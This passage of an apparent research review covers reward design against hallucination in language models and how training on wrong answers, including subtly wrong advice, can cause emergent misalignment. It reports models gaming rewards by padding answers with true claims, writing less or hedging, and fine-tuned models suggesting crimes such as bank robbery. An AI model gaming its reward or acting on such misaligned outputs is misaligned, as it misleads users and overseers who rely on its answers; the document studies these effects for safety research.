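The weights may not work this way in practice. An embedding model measures how similar a claim is in meaning to each sentence in the answer, and the claim's weight is the highest of these similarities. A trivial fact in a sentence of its own matches that sentence almost perfectly, so it should get a weight close to 1. A wrong dose in a long sentence about several things would probably match less closely and get a lower weight. Dou and colleagues describe the weights as a measure of how central a claim is, but the formula doesn't account for harm to a patient.

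To save time, the system reuses earlier verdicts on similar claims. The paper acknowledges that the system may therefore treat claims with slightly different doses as the same. The step that merges similar claims could make the same mistake.

The method also varies the strength of the penalty with the quality of the answer. An LLM judge first scores the answer from 0 to 1 against a list of medical criteria. The total reward is this task score minus a fraction of the penalty:

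| Task score | Fraction of the penalty that applies |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1% |
| 0.80 | 8% |
| 0.85 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 92% |
| 0.95 | 99% |

The idea is to let the model learn to give useful medical answers before punishing it for false details. But an answer with a higher task score can then earn a lower reward. If false claims make up a fifth of the total weight, an answer with a task score of 0.80 earns 0.785, while one with a task score of 0.90 earns 0.715. This reversal can occur whenever false claims exceed about 8% of the total weight.

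Training with the penalty still reduced hallucinations on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. The share of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% and the share of uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%, while the model's quality score fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a plain penalty on the share of false claims reduced hallucinations about as much but lowered quality far more.

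That comparison changed both the weights and the variable penalty, so it doesn't show whether the weights helped. The hallucination rates are also just the share of all claims that are false, which a model can lower by padding its answers with true claims. Counts of false claims per answer would be better evidence that the model hadn't learned to pad.

### Severity weights for image captions

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) is closer to a reward based on severity. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to write detailed image captions, where an error can be an invented object or a missing one. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, lists the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, checks each against the image, and labels any error on either side with one of three levels of severity. The main version of the reward compares the two captions:

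reward = 0.5 − 0.5 × (weighted errors in the model's caption − weighted errors in the reference) ÷ (highest weight × number of differences)

Suppose the model's caption and the reference caption differ in five places. The model's caption invents a dog, a severe error, and the reference gets a shade of blue wrong, a slight error. If all errors have the same weight, the reward is 0.5, which is a tie between the captions. If slight errors have a weight of 1 and severe errors a weight of 2, the reward is 0.45.

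The table shows how three sets of weights affected captions of 160 test images.

| Weights for the three levels | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Heavier weights led to fewer hallucinations but more missing facts. This is probably because the judge rates omissions as less severe than inventions, so leaving out a doubtful detail carries a smaller penalty than getting it wrong. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. For example, a blind person who relies on the caption to cross a room might prefer a caption that invents a chair to one that omits a step.

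These counts treat every hallucination alike, so they don't show whether the remaining ones were milder. A shift toward milder hallucinations would be the most direct evidence that severity weights reduce severe ones in particular.

The same model also wrote the reference captions for training and judged the captions in both training and the test. Three experts who checked about 300 of its test labels found 87% of them correct. GPT-5.2 agreed with the model only moderately on the number of hallucinations in each caption (a correlation of 0.54) and less on the number of missing facts (0.33), so the table's figures for omissions are less reliable than those for hallucinations.

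*ClaimDiff-RL* also had to prevent models from avoiding penalties by hedging. A caption that describes "a dog or possibly a cat" contains no outright falsehood, so the judge counts vagueness as an error when the image is clear, and captions with many such phrases lose some of their reward. A reward that favors hedged errors over confident ones, as the Model Spec's ranking does, would need a similar safeguard.

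### An all-or-nothing reward for long answers

Another way to prevent dilution is to give no partial credit. Chen and colleagues also applied their binary reward, which they call Binary RAR (for "retrieval-augmented reward"), to long answers. They took questions from real conversations with chatbots and collected up to ten web pages about each. During training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked each whole answer against the most relevant passages for contradictions. An answer with even one contradiction gets no reward, so adding true statements can't make up for a false one.

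The reward also penalizes a wrong date as much as an invented criminal conviction. Because the checker looks only for contradictions, a made-up claim is not penalized unless a passage contradicts it. The Swiss committee from the first section would probably pass, because few web pages say that no such committee existed.

A model can exploit this reward by writing less. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of passing, an answer with 30 claims passes 21% of the time and one with 10 passes 60%. In one of the paper's experiments with a weak KL penalty, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers. A penalty three times as strong prevented this.

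The table compares training on Binary RAR with training on the VeriScore reward, which is the share of supported claims. The first three numeric columns give the percentage of claims without support. WildHallucinations is a set of questions about people, places and other subjects. AlpacaEval measures how often an LLM judge prefers the model's answers to a standard competitor's.

| Qwen3-8B | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Average | AlpacaEval |
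|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.4 | 53.0 |
| Share of supported claims | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 53.9 |

The paper's introduction gives a starting rate of 76.2 for biographies alone, while its results section gives 61.9, the average of both tests. The headline reduction of 39.3% is for that average.

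Most of the reduction came from leaving out false claims. The average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

The two rewards had similar effects on hallucination. The reward for the share of supported claims reduced the average rate by 34%, and the two models finished only 0.3 points apart on WildHallucinations. They differed more on AlpacaEval, where the score fell by 1.4% with Binary RAR and by 22.8% with the reward for the share of supported claims. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained with the latter reward tended to write vague, high-level statements that were easy to support.

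The 22.8% comes from a single test, so it is a poor summary of general ability. Over ten tests that included mathematics and coding, the average rose from 61.6 to 62.2 with Binary RAR and fell to 59.6 with the other reward. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR had a clearer lead in reducing hallucination (43% against 29%), but the other reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by only 8%.

These results don't show that the binary form is what made Binary RAR better, because the two rewards also differed in how they checked answers:

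| | Binary RAR | Share of supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker reads | The whole answer at once | One extracted claim at a time |
| What counts against the answer | A contradiction | A lack of support |
| Evidence | 8 passages of 512 tokens per answer | 4 passages of 256 tokens per claim |
| Usual length of training | 2,000 steps | 1,000 steps |

An obscure but true claim can pass the first check and fail the second. This alone could push a model toward safe generalities.

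The paper tests three other rewards to separate these effects, but none changes only the form of the reward. The first turns VeriScore into a binary reward, but an answer passes if half of its claims have support, a much looser standard than Binary RAR's. The second keeps the graded share and counts only contradictions against the answer, but still checks one claim at a time. The third has the same checker rate the whole answer from 0 to 10. This is the closest comparison, but the instructions define the rating as the checker's confidence that the answer is free of errors, with 3 or 4 for one clear contradiction and 0 to 2 for several. The rating therefore mixes the checker's confidence with the number of errors it found. All three rewards led to lower-quality answers than Binary RAR.

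### The two rewards with the same checker

A later study, *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), provides a fairer comparison between a binary reward and one based on the share of correct claims, because the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, checked the claims for both. The study trained models to answer questions from supplied documents. The table shows the percentage of answers without hallucination and a score for how well they preserved the information in the original model's answers.

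| Test and model | No hallucination, binary | No hallucination, claim share | Information kept, binary | Information kept, claim share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, Qwen3-8B | 92.8 | 94.5 | 93.5 | 95.2 |
| RAGTruth, Qwen3-8B | 89.8 | 92.0 | 55.6 | 73.8 |
| FinLLM-Eval, Qwen3-8B | 90.2 | 91.7 | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| ConFiQA, Qwen3-4B | 97.8 | 88.0 | 96.3 | 92.8 |
| RAGTruth, Qwen3-4B | 89.8 | 93.1 | 21.3 | 50.9 |
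| FinLLM-Eval, Qwen3-4B | 82.0 | 78.2 | 23.3 | 43.6 |

Here the graded reward kept more information than the binary reward in five of the six comparisons, often by a wide margin. It also produced more answers without any hallucination in four of the six, even though the binary reward is given for exactly those answers.

The KL penalty may explain the conflict with Chen and colleagues' results. The training formula in *BALTO* doesn't include one, so nothing in it would stop a model with a binary reward from cutting its answers short. The tasks also differed, and a model that answers from supplied documents has less need to guess. The two studies suggest that the checker and the KL penalty matter at least as much as whether the reward is binary or graded.

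### Penalties for single words and sentences

Each of these rewards is a single number for the whole answer, so training discourages the true parts of a bad answer along with the false ones. Li, Guo and colleagues found that in financial answers by Qwen3-8B, only 2.8% of the tokens were part of a hallucination on average, but almost 95% of groups of eight answers contained at least one hallucinated claim.

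Their own method gives each token a separate advantage. Tokens that make a claim false get −1 each. Tokens in supported claims evenly split a positive advantage equal in size to the total penalty, and all other tokens get 0. If one token gets −1 and 20 are in supported claims, each of the 20 gets +0.05. An answer without errors gets no adjustment, so the model gains nothing by adding safe claims to it.

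This method had the highest share of answers without hallucinations in all six comparisons. It also did better than both rewards in the table on a combined score, which multiplies that share by the information kept. But on two of the three tests, training lowered the 4B model's combined score because its answers lost so much information.

The method depends on the checker finding the exact words that are wrong. When the researchers applied the penalty to the whole false claim instead, the combined score on the financial test fell from 53.6 to 38.6. Mislabelling a fifth of the supported tokens as false reduced the score to 33.2, while missing a fifth of the false tokens reduced it only to 48.7. Human annotators found that about 19% of the claims the checker flagged as hallucinations were not hallucinations.

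The total penalty for an error also grows with the number of tokens in it. The "7" in "7 grams" is one token, while an invented committee of Swiss pharmacists takes several, so the harmless invention would get the larger penalty.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, score each sentence in a model's reasoning 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The method reverses the sign of the advantage for supported sentences in an answer with a negative advantage, and for contradicted sentences in an answer with a positive advantage. In the *BALTO* experiments, the method usually kept more information than the token-level method but left more hallucinations.

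### A customer-support agent in use

Most of this research tests models on benchmarks. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, used a graded reward to train an agent that now answers real customers of the technology company T-Tech about its referral program. The agent looks up rules and customer records before it replies. Leaving out a bonus for looking things up and several penalties, its reward is:

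reward = precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage)

Precision is the share of the agent's claims that its sources support. Coverage is the share of the verified claims in a human operator's reply that also appear in the agent's answer.

| Answer | Precision | Coverage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but beside the point | 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| True but incomplete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Complete, with 2 of 10 claims false | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
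| The same answer with ten trivial truths added | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Rewarding coverage discourages the agent from saying too little, but the last row shows that dilution can still raise the reward. The complete answer with two false claims also gets a higher reward than the true but incomplete one, though it would be a bad choice if one of the false claims were about money.

Stoianov and colleagues tested each part of the reward separately. With coverage alone, a GPT-5.5 judge found hallucinations in 76.7% of the agent's text answers. With precision alone, it found them in 24.8%, but 61.8% of the replies addressed what the customer wanted, compared with 86.8% for coverage alone.

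Penalties for particular mistakes brought a large improvement. Professional assessors reviewed 674 answers, and the researchers turned the recurring errors, such as confusing the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it, into yes-or-no checks with different weights. They then replaced a general penalty for breaking the rules with these checks and a penalty for missing the customer's need. This reduced the hallucination rate from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the share of replies that met the customer's need rose from 60.5% to 70.5%.

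The final version went through a nine-day trial with real customers, alongside an agent based on the same model that had learned by imitating GPT-5.5's answers. Assessors reviewed 800 conversations with each:

| | Imitation | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Unsupported factual claims | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Conversations closed without a human operator | 82.2% | 84.4% |

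This is the best evidence in this section that a reward against false claims can also reduce serious errors, because people rated the severity and the customers were real. Unsupported claims fell by about 88% and critical errors by about 71%. Critical errors were slightly more common than unsupported claims in the final agent's conversations, so at least some must have been of another kind, such as leaving out something important. A reward that only checks whether claims are true would not penalize those errors.

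In a second trial, the agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the company's older scripted bot. That result reflects the whole system, including a better knowledge base and new tools, so it is weak evidence of the reward's effect. Neither trial included an agent trained with a binary reward.

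## What models learn from wrong answers of different severity

The effect of a wrong answer in training data depends first on how training uses it. A model becomes less likely to answer "7 grams" if that is the rejected answer in a preference pair, and more likely to if it is among the answers to imitate. Researchers have tried both methods with wrong answers that range from plausible to absurd. That scale measures how hard an error is to spot, not how much harm it does, and "7 grams" is both plausible and dangerous.

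### Near misses presented as wrong

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured how much a model gains from answers marked as wrong. They made two copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model. They trained one on correct answers to school science questions and the other on incorrect answers to the same questions. To choose among the options of a new question, they compared the two copies:

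score = log p_correct(option) − log p_incorrect(option)

Here p_correct and p_incorrect are the probabilities that the two copies give to an option, and the logarithms are averages per character, so that long options aren't at a disadvantage. The method chooses the option with the highest score. The second copy learns to produce wrong answers, so subtracting its log probability penalizes the options it rates as likely.

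One question asks which substance is a compound. Table salt is correct, and salt water, which is a mixture, is a near miss. With invented values, the scores might look like this:

| Option | Copy trained on correct answers | Copy trained on incorrect answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table salt | −0.50 | −0.90 | +0.40 |
| Salt water | −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.05 |

The first copy alone would rank salt water slightly above table salt. The second copy gives salt water a much higher probability than table salt, so the combined score favors table salt.

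This raised accuracy far more than training on correct answers alone. ARC is the set of science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks which of several endings best continues a text.

| Model and test | Before training | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |

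On ARC, most of Mistral-7B's gain came between 64 and 256 wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, while each doubling of the correct answers added less than one. The jump also appeared when Hamdan and Yuret used the original model instead of the copy trained on correct answers. They argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't supply the facts needed for different questions, so the model must have known those facts already.

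They then varied the plausibility of the wrong answers. For the question about compounds, the wrong answer could be a near miss ("salt water"), an answer to another science question ("reduce the energy requirements") or a phrase from an unrelated test ("is playing the piano"). The more plausible the wrong answers were, the more they helped. Near misses raised accuracy to about 81%, and even the unrelated phrases raised it to 70%, compared with 66% from correct answers alone.

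A phrase about a piano may help with chemistry because a copy trained on unrelated answers learns to ignore the question, so its probabilities mostly reflect how common a wording is. Subtracting them would remove the advantage that familiar phrases have over unfamiliar ones. That would help on any multiple-choice test, whatever the model learned about errors.

A simple explanation for the extra gain from near misses is that every wrong option in the test is a near miss of the same kind, so training on them is direct practice. On HellaSwag, where a language model wrote the wrong endings, the second copy may partly have learned to recognise machine-written text. The method also can't easily generate answers, so these results don't show how much near misses would help a chatbot.

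### Convincing solutions with wrong answers

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested a similar idea on models that write out full solutions to mathematics problems. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to write convincing wrong solutions, using GRPO with a reversed reward:

| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Required format, wrong answer | 1, plus a bonus for convincing reasoning and a bonus for coherence |
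| Required format, right answer | The bonus for coherence only |
| Wrong format | −1 |

The bonus for convincing reasoning came from a small reward model trained to score right solutions above wrong ones, so the writer received the highest reward for wrong solutions that this model scored as if they were right. In one example, a convincing wrong solution scored 3.34, the correct solution scored 3.21, and an ordinary wrong solution scored −3.13.

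Di and colleagues then used the convincing solutions as the rejected answers in preference pairs, with the target model's own correct solutions as the preferred ones. After ordinary reinforcement learning, they trained three models on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they tried rejected answers from ordinary sampling and from a model that had learned from an LLM judge's ratings. The table gives the average score over seven tests. The published averages are the sum of the seven scores divided by eight, so the figures here are recalculated.

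| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Plus ordinary wrong solutions | Plus judge-trained wrong solutions | Plus convincing wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 28.3 |

Training on convincing wrong solutions scored 0.9 to 5.0 points higher than training on ordinary wrong ones, but only 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than reinforcement learning alone, a difference that could easily be noise. The abstract claims an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, but that number matches the gap to a different baseline, in which the model was then trained to imitate wrong solutions.

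A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence that plausibility matters. When Di and colleagues applied their method to Qwen2.5-7B without the earlier reinforcement learning, the average rose from 40.3 to 42.3. Removing the bonus for convincing reasoning eliminated this gain, leaving the average at 40.1.

The convincing solutions also differed in their errors, mostly applying a false fact or the wrong theorem within an orderly argument, while ordinary wrong solutions mostly had faulty logic. A model might learn more from the convincing errors because they are harder to spot, or because they expose gaps in its knowledge. Only one small reward model scored how convincing the solutions were, and in a separate test it picked the correct solution from a pair 81% of the time.

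### Three ways to construct a failed attempt

Wrong answers can also restore a training signal that has disappeared. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong or all right. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 mathematics problems that a model had solved in eight attempts out of eight. During training, they made two of the eight answers to each of these problems wrong. The six right answers then each have an advantage of +0.58, and the two wrong ones each have −1.73.

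They compared three ways to construct the wrong answers:

- Change the final answer of a correct solution and leave the reasoning as it is.
- Keep the beginning of the reasoning and have the model continue toward a wrong answer chosen in advance.
- Ask the model to write an incorrect solution from scratch.

The table shows the average score over eight tests of mathematics, general reasoning and following instructions.

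| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO without constructed failures | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Changed final answer | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Continued toward a wrong answer | 30.3 | 37.3 |
| Incorrect solution from scratch | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Of the three, the solution with a changed final answer has the smallest share of wrong content, but training on it gave the worst results. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B scored 4.0% after this training, compared with 27.4% after plain GRPO. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between successful reasoning and an artificial wrong answer. The mismatch is harmful because the penalty also falls on the correct reasoning, as with the single rewards for long answers in the previous section.

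So a near miss isn't always a good negative example. In Hamdan and Yuret's experiment, the answer was a short phrase that was entirely wrong, whereas here only the final answer was wrong.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the wrong text itself mattered by calculating the advantages as if a group contained failures, without adding any. For Qwen3-4B, every version did worse than plain GRPO. For Qwen3-1.7B, adding three imaginary failures gave 30.7, close to the 31.5 from real wrong solutions, so the smaller model may have gained mostly from a stronger push toward its right answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, wrong solutions written from scratch raised the average only from 25.0 to 25.6, and the score fell on five of the eight tests.

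### Wrong advice presented as right

A model trained on wrong answers presented as right may repeat them. It may also behave badly in unrelated fields, even when the bad answers all come from one narrow field. This second effect is called **emergent misalignment**, and Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a small dataset) on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

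In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether wrong advice has the same effect, and whether the obviousness of the errors matters. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtle ones contained more technical detail and were harder to notice.

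The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked every copy the same 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Ten of the questions were about health, so the test was partly related to the training of the copies that had learned from health advice. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

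The correct advice didn't cause this behavior, but both kinds of wrong advice did in every field. On average, subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Wang and colleagues plot the rates for each field but describe the difference only as slight. For scale, they cite another study in which a much smaller model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

The scoring may have produced some of the difference. The grader classed absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and the researchers replaced incoherent answers with new samples. Models trained on obvious errors gave more of these absurd answers. Suppose two models each give 60 harmful answers out of 100, but 20 of the second model's harmful answers are too absurd to count. The first model scores 60%, while the second scores about 50%, because 40 of its 80 remaining answers are harmful. The gap was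 slight to begin with, so the safest reading is that subtle errors were about as bad as obvious ones.

### Why a model might generalise from bad advice

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to **personas**, characters whose style a model learns to imitate from its original training text, some of them malicious or sarcastic. Training on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give it, because that is an easy way to make the advice more probable. Those personas also behave badly in other ways, so the model's behavior gets worse in general.

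The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features that people can try to interpret. The researchers looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers. The one with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned copies led to fewer such answers.

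Subtle and obvious errors strengthened partly different features. Obvious errors tended to activate features linked to sarcasm, while subtle errors tended to activate one linked to understatement. The copies trained on subtle errors were also less likely to recommend illegal actions, even though their overall misalignment was slightly higher. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that absurd advice is typical of someone joking, while detailed, plausible bad advice is typical of someone who wants to mislead.

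Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without any wrong answers to copy. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it too became misaligned. Some models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy persona" or similar characters in their written reasoning. This is another reason to check whether graders accept wrong answers, although this grader rewarded errors on purpose.

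### How much wrong advice does it take?

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Making 25% of the health answers subtly wrong was enough to cause misalignment, while for code it took 75% insecure answers. In both fields, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the answers were wrong, a level at which the models' answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment.

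Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o, using training data in which 10% to 90% of the answers were correct. When most of the data was wrong, the models trained on subtle errors behaved worse than those trained on obvious errors in finance and law, but not in health. As the share of correct answers rose, the effect of subtle errors faded faster than that of obvious ones. Subtle errors also did less damage to the models' answers in the field the training data covered.

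This is weak support, partly because the paper describes the effects of data with 10% to 25% wrong answers as insignificant in its results section but dramatic in its conclusion. In its charts, the point for 100% correct data is the original GPT-4o, with no extra training. A gap between that model and one trained on 90% correct data could therefore come from the fine-tuning itself. Ouyang and colleagues also saw broad misbehavior only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, a much higher threshold than the 25% in OpenAI's health experiment.

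### Doubts about the effect

Deliberate errors may not represent the mistakes in ordinary training data. Wang and colleagues also trained models on datasets in which people had made the errors, including wrong mathematics solutions and code with real security flaws, but found no clear effect. Some models gave misaligned answers, but they were also rambling or confused. Once the researchers set a limit on incoherence, misalignment fell below 1% for every dataset, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. They don't rule out that other human data could cause misalignment. Still, an honest mistake about a paracetamol dose is probably much less likely to change a model's general behavior than thousands of answers written to mislead.

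In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust the effect is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round caused misalignment, as earlier work had found. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to reverse it, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the second round.

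The length difference mainly explains the apparently quick and lasting recovery, but it doesn't explain away the original misalignment. It is also a reason to repeat OpenAI's comparison using answers of equal length, because subtly wrong answers with more technical detail may also be longer. Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden change in the model's weights that an earlier study had linked to misalignment. They found one early in training, but it didn't coincide with a change in behavior.

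Another problem is that a single misalignment rate can hide what has changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and hallucination. They express each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

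shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 10% of its answers before training and 28% afterwards, the shift is 0.18 ÷ 0.9, or 0.2.

Domingues and colleagues compared these shifts with the usual single rate, which comes from eight general questions. The single rate closely tracked the overall amount of change, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but it often missed differences in the kind of change. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. A dataset of wrong mathematics answers produced a single rate of zero, averaged over the eight models, but a shift of 0.31 in deception. A slightly higher overall rate for subtle errors therefore doesn't show that they make a model worse in every respect, and OpenAI's results on illegal actions suggest they don't.

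The average shift on the benchmark also varied widely between models, from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two were the most recent models in the study, so newer models may be harder to misalign in this way, but Domingues and colleagues suggest a different reason for Qwen3.8-27B's small shift. They trained small sets of added weights instead of the whole model, and in Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design these weights reach fewer of the parts that combine information across a text. They also trained each model only once on each dataset.

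### What this means for filtering training data

Developers often filter training data before using it, and obvious errors are the easiest to remove. The results on wrong advice suggest that the errors hardest to spot may matter at least as much. Suppose a dataset has 6,000 answers, of which 1,500 are obviously wrong and 1,500 subtly wrong. A filter that removes 95% of the obvious errors, 30% of the subtle ones and no correct answers would leave 4,125 answers. Of these, 75 would be obviously wrong and 1,050, or about 25%, subtly wrong. That is roughly the share that caused misalignment in OpenAI's health experiment.

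The risk is probably greatest for data written by a language model, because one bad instruction or faulty model can produce thousands of errors with the same slant. Developers would learn more from having an expert check a random sample of this data than from counting the errors an automatic filter removed. Those who can read their model's activations could also watch for features like the toxic persona, which responded to wrong data before ordinary tests did.

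When a filter catches a subtle error, a developer may still be able to use it as the rejected answer in a preference pair, where plausible mistakes have worked better than ordinary ones. If only one step is wrong, penalising that step alone would be safer.
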